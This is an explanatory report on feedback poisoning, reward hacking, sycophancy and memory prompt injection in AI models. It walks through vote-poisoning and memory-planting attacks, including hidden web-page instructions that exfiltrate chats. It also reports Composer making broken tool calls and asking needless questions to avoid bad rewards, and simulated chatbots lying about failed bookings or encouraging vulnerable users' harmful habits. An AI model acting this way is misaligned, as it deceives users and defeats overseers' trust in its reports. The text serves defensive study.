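This example simplifies by treating each question separately. A real reward model uses the same weights for all questions, so honest votes on similar questions could weaken the attack, and the false votes could also damage answers about other bridges.

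### Defences against the ten votes

The table shows how several defences would affect the count. The attacker casts all ten votes from one account, except in the row with three accounts.

| What the developer does | True to false | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every vote | 3 to 11 | −1.30 |
| Counts each person once | 3 to 2 | 0.41 |
| Counts each account once, but the attacker has three | 3 to 4 | −0.29 |
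| Discards a fifth of the votes at each end | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| Waits for six times as many honest votes | 18 to 16 | 0.12 |

Counting only one rating per person on each question restores the true answer's lead and barely affects honest users, since few of them rate the same question ten times. A general limit of fifty ratings a day wouldn't stop someone who needs only ten. The software also has to recognise differently worded requests as the same question, because an attacker can easily vary the wording. Hillel and colleagues found that their attack worked at least as well with several phrasings as with one.

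Someone can get around the limit with fake accounts, and three are enough for this question. Identity checks, such as asking for a phone number or payment details, make fake accounts harder to create. But they don't stop three friends from acting together, or a hired annotator whom the developer already knows, like the one in Rando and Tramèr's attack. The checks may also discourage honest users from rating, which would make it even easier to control the ratings on obscure questions.

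Trimmed averages, which discard the highest and lowest values, work well against extreme scores on a wide scale, but not against votes for one of two answers, since no such vote is extreme. Discarding a fifth of the 14 votes at each end, rounded down to two, removes two of the three true votes and only two of the eleven false ones, which strengthens the attack. The median of two-way votes is the majority answer, so it helps only if a limit per person has already put the attacker in the minority, as when it cuts the eleven false votes to two.

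A developer could instead divide users at random into five groups, train a reward model on each group's votes and use the median of the five scores. An attacker with one account could then corrupt only one of the five models. But the developer would have to train five reward models, and with only four honest voters, at least one group would have no honest vote on the bridge.

Outlier detection has a similar problem, because the false votes are the majority on this question and the three honest votes look unusual. Account behaviour is more informative. An account that rates the same obscure question ten times in the same direction stands out, and so does a user who dictates an answer and then rewards the model for repeating it. Discarding such ratings would remove the ones that the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* relies on, although an attacker might try hinting at the answer instead. Detection is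 harder if the attacker can write the answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their planted answers closely resembled the originals.

Delaying the use of ratings gives honest votes time to accumulate. If honest votes keep favoring the true answer 3 to 1, it regains the lead once there are 24 of them, at 18 to 16 including the attacker's votes. If the first four took a month, 24 would take six months, and the attacker can vote again in the meantime. A shorter delay may still be worthwhile because it gives the developer time to find and delete suspicious votes before training. Deleting them after training doesn't undo their effect on the weights.

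Tests before release can catch an attack only if they cover its subject. General tests are of little use here, since Hillel and colleagues' model kept its general knowledge and the corrupted reward models in the earlier studies judged ordinary comparisons as accurately as before. A developer could put the questions that users had voted on to both the old and the new model, and have someone review the answers that changed. The reviewer would see the changed answer about the bridge mixed in with every improvement the developer wanted. Insecure code is easier to catch, because a standard security scan can check any program for the same fault.

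Neither Hillel and colleagues nor Rando and Tramèr tested these defences against their attacks, so the case for them here rests on the arithmetic. Companies may already use some of them, but outsiders can't evaluate the safeguards in commercial systems, as Hillel and colleagues point out.

Baumgärtner and colleagues simulated a different defence: training the reward model on data from a different source than the language model's training examples. The poisoned language model still wrote answers with the planted mentions, but a clean reward model rarely ranked those answers first until most of the answers contained the mentions. The researchers only re-ranked existing answers and did not continue training with the clean model's choices. For the village bridge, this defence would help only if the other source had information about the bridge.

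### When rewards can't be poisoned cheaply

Some learning problems resist poisoning even without a defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from rewards over many rounds of a task. The attacker sees each reward, can alter it before it reaches the agent, and wants the agent to follow a particular policy (a rule for what to do in each situation). An attack counts as efficient if the total alteration grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average alteration per round approaches zero.

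Their result applies to linear decision problems, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the probabilities of what happens next have a similar form. Suppose an assistant learns which hotels to book, and the only feature is the number of stars, so the reward is w × stars with a positive w. The attacker wants it to choose a two-star hotel over a four-star one. To change the two-star hotel's reward, the attacker would have to intervene at every booking, so an attack that intervenes only rarely has to leave that reward alone. But that reward determines w, and with w fixed the four-star hotel always scores twice as much, so no such attack can work.

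Now suppose there is a second feature, whether a hotel has a pool, and the four-star hotel has one. The attacker can lower the reward whenever the assistant books a hotel with a pool. Once the assistant has learned to avoid pools, it chooses the two-star hotel on its own, and the attacker rarely has to lower the reward again.

The general test likewise looks for altered weights that leave the rewards for the attacker's chosen actions unchanged and make those actions better than every alternative by some margin in every situation the chosen policy leads to. If the largest possible margin is above zero, an attack that needs little tampering exists. Otherwise, no such attack can be guaranteed to work, even against standard learning methods with no protection. Ordinary optimisation software can calculate this margin when the numbers of situations and actions are finite.

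Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on linear approximations of three simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum. Depending on the task, the attacker succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of the cases where the test predicted success, and failed in 88 to 93 per cent of the cases where it predicted failure. They give no guarantee for the original tasks, which aren't linear, and they don't test language models. Their attacker can also alter every reward, which makes it much more powerful than a user who can only submit ratings.

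Still, the result suggests that false ratings can most easily change claims that little else depends on. The date of the village bridge is such a claim, like the pool, so an attacker can change it without contradicting much honest data. It would probably be harder to make a model deny that bridges need foundations, since that claim affects many other answers that people have rated.

### Detecting a harmful reward function

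Some training services let customers supply the whole reward function. The customer provides tasks and a program that scores the model's answers, and the provider trains the model on those scores. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) attacked Tinker, a deployed commercial service of this kind, with a reward function that gave high scores to harmful answers. The attack can cost as little as 20 dollars. Across three safety tests, it raised the average harmfulness score of the open model GPT-OSS-20B from about 2 to 67, as judged by another model. The attack gave the customer a harmful model of their own but did not change the one other people use.

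Their defence, also called Bait, tests the reward function while training is under way. For each task, the model normally writes a group of 24 answers, which the customer's program scores. In about half of the groups, the provider secretly replaces six answers with openly harmful ones from a separate model. It then computes

δ = average score of the harmful answers − average score of the others

If the harmful answers average 8 points and the others 1, δ is 7, which suggests the program rewards harm. When δ is zero or above, the provider reverses the sign of all the scores in the group, so training steers the model away from what the customer rewarded. The provider leaves the planted answers out of the training.

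Because Tinker doesn't let customers change this part of the training, Huang and colleagues tested the defence on their own system, with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Bait reduced the average harmfulness score after an attack from 49.7 to 14.5 across a number game, simulated household tasks and online shopping. Accuracy on the legitimate tasks was 68.6 per cent with Bait and 68.0 without it. The protection was weaker for online shopping, where the harmfulness score was still 22 and varied widely between runs.

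Bait missed fewer than 10 per cent of the harmful groups, but early in training it also wrongly flagged up to 75 per cent of legitimate ones. These false alarms did little damage because the model usually failed the task at that stage and all its answers scored zero, so reversing the scores changed nothing. Bait increased training time by 3.8 per cent and GPU memory use by 46.7 per cent, mostly because the harmful model has to run alongside the one in training.

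An attacker who knows about Bait can set the highest scores in each group to zero, hoping that these include the planted answers. This raised the share of missed groups to about 30 per cent but did not make the trained model noticeably more harmful. Some of the zeroed answers came from the model in training, which were the answers the attacker wanted to reward. With only one planted answer per group, the same attack worked better, raising the harmfulness score from 6.1 to 13.7. Huang and colleagues tried only this way around Bait. An attacker who could recognise the planted answers by their style, for example, might do better.

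Bait wouldn't catch the person who cast the ten votes about the bridge. It detects a reward function that prefers openly harmful answers, but this voter could rate every other question honestly and lie only about one date. A developer could mix known false answers into what raters see and check who prefers them, but this would expose the voter only if one of those answers was about that bridge. If the raters were members of the public, the developer would also be deliberately showing false answers to people who had asked a real question.

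## How can feedback mislead an agent when nobody is attacking it?

The person who cast ten false votes about the village bridge and the dishonest rater in the experiments by Hilel and colleagues both knew their feedback was false. But a model can also be misled by ratings that every user gave in good faith, because a rating records what someone thought of an answer at the time, which may differ from how much good the answer did.

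### What a signal leaves out

A designer who wants a returns agent to solve customers' problems can't measure that directly, so they have to train it on a proxy, a signal that is easy to record and usually rises and falls with the goal. One such proxy is the rating a customer gives at the end of the chat. Customers tend to give high ratings when the agent has solved their problem, but also when it refunds shoes they have worn for a year.

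Training on a proxy often helps at first. Suppose the rating equals the agent's competence plus its generosity with the shop's money, while the benefit to the shop equals competence minus generosity. An agent with 5 points of competence and no generosity scores 5 on both. Training first removes mistakes, which raises competence and both scores to 8. Once few mistakes are left, the easiest way to raise the rating is to give money away. Three points of generosity raise the rating to 11 but lower the benefit back to 5, a decline that someone watching only the ratings would miss.

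This is a case of Goodhart's law, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured the trade-off in the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which answers users would mark with a heart. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages receive one, but people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much the heart score counted alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

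In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7 per cent when the heart score was weighted at 0.1 and by 28 per cent at 0.3. The helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The most visible change was a bubblier tone. When training pushed the heart score too far, the model began ending replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" People often give a heart as they end a conversation warmly, so farewells are associated with hearts whether or not the answer helped.

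The reward model had looked reliable because, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts. Nobody had trained those versions to raise the score, though. After the researchers trained the chatbot to do so, the score still predicted hearts, but more hearts no longer meant more helpful answers. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data hardly changed this, so the researchers relied on the separate safety score to counteract it.

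*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators, because the data from users remained noisy after extensive filtering. The researchers tried five user signals and kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, but used them only to select training examples. They also filtered the comparisons by how much the two answers differed in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer answers just for being longer or having more emojis.

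These measures probably bring the reward closer to the company's goal, but that goal was engagement, meaning how widely and deeply people used the characters. Seven of the eight models launched to the public raised engagement. Better annotation doesn't show whether the extra conversation left people better off.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This tendency to please the user at the expense of honest advice is usually called sycophancy.

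OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

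It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't describe a test with only the ratings removed.

OpenAI's automated tests before release looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. A live test with a small number of users also went well. Such tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so this one partly repeated the training signal. If people reward flattery in the ratings used for training, they will probably reward it in the live test too. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results, released the update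 and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Going back was simple because the company still had the old weights, but it didn't help any user who had already acted on bad advice over the weekend.

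OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a release over problems with a model's personality or reliability, even when live tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to consider an optional trial phase. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help with advice that pleases someone today but that they regret next month. Long-term satisfaction is harder to train on, though, and Han and colleagues found that very long-term outcomes, such as whether a person keeps using the chatbot, can be much harder to predict from individual answers.

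### A new model every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in coding agent, Composer, and retrains the agent on users' reactions in a cycle that takes about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) from real use, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and runs automatic tests for regressions. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

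Feedback stays relevant when training uses it quickly. If users react to one version of an agent and training adjusts a much later one, the behaviour they reacted to may already have changed, so training is more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps.

In live comparisons with Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor reports no sample sizes or margins of error. The first measure is also only a proxy for the quality of an edit, since a user may keep an edit with a fault nobody has noticed.

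Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid bad rewards by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1, and a broken call is discarded and counts as 0. On a task with a 30 per cent chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a broken call. Broken calls can become more common without ever being rewarded. Training makes failed attempts less likely, and some of the probability they lose can shift to broken calls, which training doesn't penalise. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then score −1, so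 an honest attempt would be better whenever it had any chance of success. The account doesn't explain how the engineers noticed the problem.

The second way was to ask needless questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Such questions are appropriate when a request is unclear, but the reward never discouraged them, and Composer edited less and less. The engineers caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

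In both cases, the fault lay in how Cursor turned events into rewards, and the users' reactions may have been sensible. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulation, because people want working code and complain when they don't get it, so each attempt to cheat serves as a bug report. That is plausible for failures that annoy people, but it offers less protection against flattery, which the people in OpenAI's live test seem to have enjoyed. With a fast cycle, a mistake in the reward also reaches users within hours, although the fix can reach them just as fast.

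### Users who reward harmful answers

An average can look good while a few people get much worse answers than everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, before the GPT-4o update. They had other language models play users and rate answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. They then trained Llama on the ratings with KTO, the method for single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the process over several rounds.

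In one scenario, the assistant tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a destructive habit and rewards the chatbot for approving, so it learned to encourage the habit. Harmful behaviour like this appeared within a few rounds.

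Users probably wouldn't all reward such answers, so the researchers made most of the therapy users sensible and only 2 per cent susceptible. The chatbot learned to use details in users' backgrounds to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged harmful habits only in the susceptible group. Treating the groups differently earned the highest possible reward, because sensible users punished bad advice and susceptible ones rewarded it. The result held even when the background didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

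Harm that affects only a small group is easy to miss. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible and a tester samples 100 users at random, there is a 13 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that the sample includes no susceptible users. If it includes two, the problem shows up in only two conversations out of 100. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change after training, even when all users were susceptible. When only 2 per cent were, the tests showed no difference from the original model.

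The researchers tried two remedies, with mixed results. Adding safety examples to every round, up to 75 per cent of the data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That often helped, but in the booking scenario the assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. The filtering model had more trouble recognising this as harmful.

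Williams and colleagues chose scenarios where they expected problems, and they acknowledge that one, in which users ask for advice about risky behaviour, was unrealistic. Their experiments involved no real users. Their main model is small and now old, but they found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Later evidence from real products supports part of their argument. OpenAI's account links users' ratings to a more sycophantic model that passed its tests, and the hearts experiment at Meta shows that a model can learn an empty way to please real people. Neither account compares susceptible users with others, so the evidence that a model will single out a minority still comes from simulation. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Memory could plausibly supply the personal details needed for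 such targeting. Williams and colleagues had suggested that a model with memory might behave harmfully only towards a person with a particular profile.

### Learning the wrong lesson without retraining

An agent can adjust to feedback without changing its weights, because earlier results are in its context window or memory. For example, an agent that writes a shop's social media posts might see how many replies each one got. If a sarcastic post about a competitor got the most replies, the agent may make the next one harsher, and replies and insults may increase together.

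In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it misevolution when an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to harmful results. They examine four ways this can happen: an agent can retrain its own model, add to its memory, create or adopt tools, or rearrange its workflow, the sequence of steps it follows to handle a task.

To test memory, they had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and condense its experience into strategies. They then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without these strategies in its context. With a different model, they also tested a workflow that an automatic search had optimised for ordinary coding tasks. The table shows the results in per cent, including those after they added a warning to the prompt.

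| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory | Harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The optimised workflow, which looked harmless, wrote three solutions and then combined them or chose among them, preferring detail. For a harmful request, the most detailed solution was often the most dangerous. For example, one program contacted an attacker's server, while another only printed a message. The warning for this workflow was an instruction to pay attention to safety when combining or choosing solutions. The warning for memory told the agent to treat old experiences as references and to decide independently. Both warnings helped, but neither restored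 the original behaviour.

A second memory experiment dealt with feedback directly. The researchers wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the ratings they had earned. In one case, a medical agent's records led it to reassure a person who had been shot and advise them to breathe deeply. Across seven models, the agents harmed the interests of the user or the business in an average of 71.8 per cent of cases with the memories and in none without them. The warning reduced the average to 51.4 per cent.

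The researchers wrote the histories to contain a misleading pattern, so the 71.8 per cent figure measures how agents respond to such a history, not how often they acquire one. A longer simulation shows one way an agent can acquire one. A customer service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. In the preceding rounds it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The measurements are coarse because each test used only ten requests, but the logs record what the agent learned and when.

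Safety declined more slowly when models retrained on tasks they had written themselves, but it still fell step by step, even when those tasks contained nothing harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent.

Reusing a tool can lead an agent to act unsafely. An agent might write a program for unpacking archives and later use it on a stranger's archive without checking whether the files inside would overwrite something important. In 25 tests of such reuse, eight models acted unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time on average. Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool and checking it again before reuse, but they did not test this. They also report that agents rarely rejected outside software in which the researchers had planted harmful code, though this result concerns attacks more than feedback. Telling Qwen3-235B to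 check for safety first raised its rejection rate from 7.28 to 69.0 per cent.

### Signals that the agent's own actions change

The refund agent learned from ratings that its own generosity had raised. Many other signals also depend on what an agent does. A pricing agent that treats market prices as evidence of what customers will pay can raise those prices if competitors copy its increases. If an agent makes the complaints form harder to find, complaints fall and it may conclude that customers are happier.

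In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This can happen without any manipulation. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a navigation system can cause a traffic jam by recommending the same quick route to everyone leaving a concert.

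Suppose an agent arranges a shop's front page and gives a product more space the more clicks it received the week before. A good review then brings the product a lasting 100 extra clicks a week. Let a be those 100 clicks, and let xₜ be the total number of extra clicks in week t, including any that come from additional space. If each extra click this week leads to ε extra clicks next week, then

xₜ₊₁ = a + εxₜ

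If the total starts at zero, it is a in the first week, a + εa in the second and a + εa + ε²a in the third. If ε is between 0 and 1, the total approaches a/(1 − ε).

| ε | First week | Second week | Third week | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 150 | 175 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 190 | 271 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 300 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 100 | 210 | 331 | no limit |

When ε is 0.5, the feedback doubles the effect of the review, and when ε is 0.9, it multiplies the effect by ten. The stronger loop takes 22 weeks to come within a tenth of its final level, compared with four weeks for the weaker one, so someone who checked it after a month would greatly underestimate the eventual effect. In reality, the number of visitors would limit the effect even when ε is 1 or more.

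*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that two consecutive changes in clicks are enough to calculate ε, the strength of the feedback, so the shop doesn't have to wait for the final level. When ε is 0.9, clicks rise by 100 in the first week and by 90 in the second, and 90/100 gives ε. Subtracting 0.9 × 100 from the second week's 190 then gives the 100 clicks due to the review. This works only if a and ε stay the same from week to week, so a holiday sale would spoil the calculation.

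Perdomo and colleagues give a more general condition for retraining to settle down. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use leaves it unchanged. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ measures how sharply the training loss (the error that training minimises) curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data changes. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, the models move closer together every round. For an agent that forecasts clicks by minimising the squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1, as in the table.

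The theorem assumes that the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least γ, that its slope never changes abruptly, and that similar models lead to similar data. It also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, no matter how often people have encountered it. The basic version assumes unlimited data.

If the condition on ε or either assumption about the loss fails, retraining may never settle. The same can happen when the data respond abruptly to predictions. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when its traffic forecast reaches a certain level, and all take it otherwise. A forecast of heavy traffic empties the road, the retrained system forecasts light traffic, the road fills up, and the cycle starts again. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise warns that retraining can quickly become unstable when the data respond in jumps.

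The theorem doesn't directly cover language models, whose training loss generally lacks the required shape. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the definition of stability by letting the data depend on a network's predictions rather than on its weights. Even so, agents may not change as smoothly as the theory requires. A single well-rated refund changed how Shao and colleagues' customer service agent treated all later customers.

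Stability also doesn't mean that the result is good. A bank that charges risky borrowers high rates may find that they default exactly as often as predicted, so retraining doesn't change the model, even though the borrowers remain worse off. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error on the data it produces, but looking for that model doesn't help either. They illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time when the forecast is 50 per cent, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that rate by 0.3 points. The stable forecast is about 64 per cent, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The optimal forecast is 75 per cent, although heads then comes up only 67.5 per cent of the time. Exaggerating reduces the error because it makes the coin more lopsided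 and therefore easier to predict.

A designer can stop a loop from growing without limit by adding a penalty for large forecasts. In Hardt's version, a penalty of strength δ divides each new forecast by 1 + δ, so forecasts under positive feedback settle whenever ε is below 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the forecast for the product with an ε of 1.1 would settle at 100/(2 − 1.1), or about 111 clicks. If the feedback is equally strong for all products, the penalty changes the size of the forecasts but keeps the products in the right order.

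The order can still be wrong if some products gain more from extra space than others. Suppose one product attracts 100 extra clicks on its merits and has an ε of 0.5, while another attracts 80 but has a striking photograph and an ε of 0.9. Without a penalty, their forecasts settle at 200 and 800. A penalty of 1 lowers the forecasts to 67 and 73, which still puts the less popular product first. A penalty of 3 gives 29 and 26, which is the right order, but both forecasts are far below the real number of clicks. The designer can't tell how large a penalty is enough without knowing the feedback for each product. The designer could find out by showing a small share of visitors the products in random positions, so that their clicks don't depend on what the agent chose to promote.

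## What has happened in products people use?

Researchers who build their own test agents can trace a planted memory from a web page to its final effect. In commercial products, outsiders usually have evidence of only part of that path, such as a demonstration on a researcher's own account or a suspicious link in an email, so the documented cases prove very different things.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and told people that it would get smarter the more they chatted with it. Tay was soon posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised two days after the launch. He said some users had coordinated an attack that exploited a vulnerability the company had overlooked, but he didn't describe the vulnerability.

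Tay became the standard example of a chatbot that learns hatred from its users, but it is unclear how much it learned from them, if anything. Many of its worst posts only repeated what users had written after the words "repeat after me", which requires no learning and doesn't by itself change what the chatbot tells the next person. Tay also wrote some offensive replies that nobody had dictated, such as bringing up Hitler when a user asked about the comedian Ricky Gervais. It may have picked these up from earlier conversations, or from the public data Microsoft had used to build it. Distinguishing the two would have required asking Tay the same questions before and after the attack, from an account that took no part in it.

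OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o is a better documented case of a product changing after training on users' ratings, although there too it is unclear how much of the model's flattery came from them.

### Demonstrations on ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon Bedrock

OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to free and most paid accounts that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that prompt injection could put false memories into ChatGPT, according to his Embrace The Red blog post *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. OpenAI closed the report, classing the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security issue.

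In June Rehberger demonstrated a complete attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS. A web page with hidden instructions made ChatGPT save a memory with an instruction to send the user's messages and its own replies to his server, in that chat and all later ones. The app did this by loading an image from a web address that contained the text, so the server received the text with the request.

OpenAI released a fix in September 2024. Candid.Technology reports that it stopped the app from leaking data through images, but that websites and documents could still get malicious instructions into memory. TechSpot calls it a partial fix. An attacker who found another way to get data out could have planted instructions in the same way as before.

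In February 2025, Rehberger showed that a document could plant memories in Google's Gemini. Gemini tended not to use its memory tool while reading outside material, so the hidden text told it to save the memory when the user next typed a common word such as "yes". Gemini then recorded that the user was 102 years old and believed the Earth was flat. Dash and colleagues later included this technique in MPBench as conditional command insertion. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low, partly because an attacker must first trick the user into opening the document. Gemini also displays a notice when it saves a memory, so an attentive user could have deleted the entry.

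The next demonstration, Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, was published in October 2025. Royce Lu and Jay Chen built a travel chatbot specifically for it on Amazon Bedrock, a service companies use to build their own agents. The chatbot could book trips and read websites, and it kept a separate memory for each user.

The victim gives the chatbot a link to a guide to US national parks that contains text hidden from human readers. The chatbot answers the victim's question normally. When the session ends, the software sends the whole conversation, including the page, to a model that summarises it for later use. The hidden text imitates the formatting that separates the conversation from the instructions for summarising it, so the model mistakes part of the page for an instruction and copies it into the summary. Amazon's default instructions also told the model never to forget any detail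 of the conversation, which probably made it easier for stray text to get into the summary.

A few days later, the victim asks the chatbot to book another trip. The software has placed the summary among the chatbot's system instructions, so the chatbot makes the booking and, unseen by the victim, also sends the details to the attacker's server.

Amazon responded that customers can easily reduce the risk by turning on Bedrock's protections, especially its filter for prompt attacks, which the researchers had left off. Unit 42 agrees that these protections can stop this particular attack. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible on a minimally protected agent, but Unit 42 used only one model, Amazon's Nova Premier, and gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often the attack would work.

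In April 2026, Unit 42 reported a separate problem in AgentCore, Amazon's newer platform for running agents. According to *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, a blog post by the security vendor SecureW2, the starter toolkit automatically gave each agent permission to read and alter the memory of every other agent in the same account. An attacker who took over one agent could therefore change the others' memories directly, without having to persuade any model to save anything. Amazon replied that nobody should use these default permissions in a live system.

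### Businesses that want assistants to remember them

The best evidence that memory manipulation is used in practice involves ordinary companies. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses were trying to get AI assistants to remember them favourably, which it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning.

Many websites now have a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the request contained the instruction visitors expect, to summarize the page, and another to remember something about the company. A financial blog told assistants to treat it as the go-to source on cryptocurrency in future conversations, and a health service told them to remember it as a source of expertise. The most aggressive requests contained whole passages of advertising copy, including product features and selling points.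 Visitors could see the full request by holding the cursor over the button and reading the web address, but few people do that.

These instructions arrive in the box where the user types, so the model receives them as the user's own words. In Rehberger's attacks, the instructions were in a web page or document that the assistant read. One of the protections Microsoft lists for its assistant, Copilot, is to distinguish the user's instructions from outside content, but that probably does little against instructions that appear to come from the user. In the terms Dash and colleagues use, the button exploits the direct channel.

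Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services and marketing. (The post's introduction gives the figures as over 50 requests and 14 industries.) All of the requests came from real businesses, not hackers or scammers. One of the companies sold security products, and one request promoted a web address that people could easily confuse with a well-known site.

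The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools, including CiteMET, a software package that supplies ready-made code for such buttons. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to build a "presence in AI memory". Companies in unrelated industries probably used such similar wording because they relied on these tools. The companies' intent is somewhat uncertain, since a site owner could install a ready-made button without reading the request inside it.

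### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft's figures count attempts and don't measure their effects. Suppose a newsletter with such a button reaches 10,000 people, 200 of them click, and half of their assistants save the memory. If ten of those 100 users later ask about the subject, the memory might change the answer for five. Microsoft would count one distinct request, just as it would if no assistant had saved anything or if the newsletter had gone to a million people.

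The post provides some evidence about the second half of this path. In an illustration with an invented website, Microsoft clicked the button and then found the site listed as a trusted source among the assistant's saved memories. But Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the real buttons, how many memories resulted, or whether any assistant later recommended a company because of such a memory. It says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot.

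The post opens with a hypothetical story about a finance chief whose company commits millions to a cloud provider because of a planted memory. Its later stories, about a small business that loses its reserves in cryptocurrency and a parent who gets incomplete advice about an online game, are also hypothetical. Laboratory results don't settle whether such outcomes are likely. Pulipaka and colleagues found that planted tastes and beliefs often influenced answers to related questions, but the preference attacks that Xie and colleagues tested rarely changed a choice. A note that a website is a trusted source is also vaguer than most of the memories in those experiments, and it might lead an assistant to cite the site more often without changing which product it recommends.

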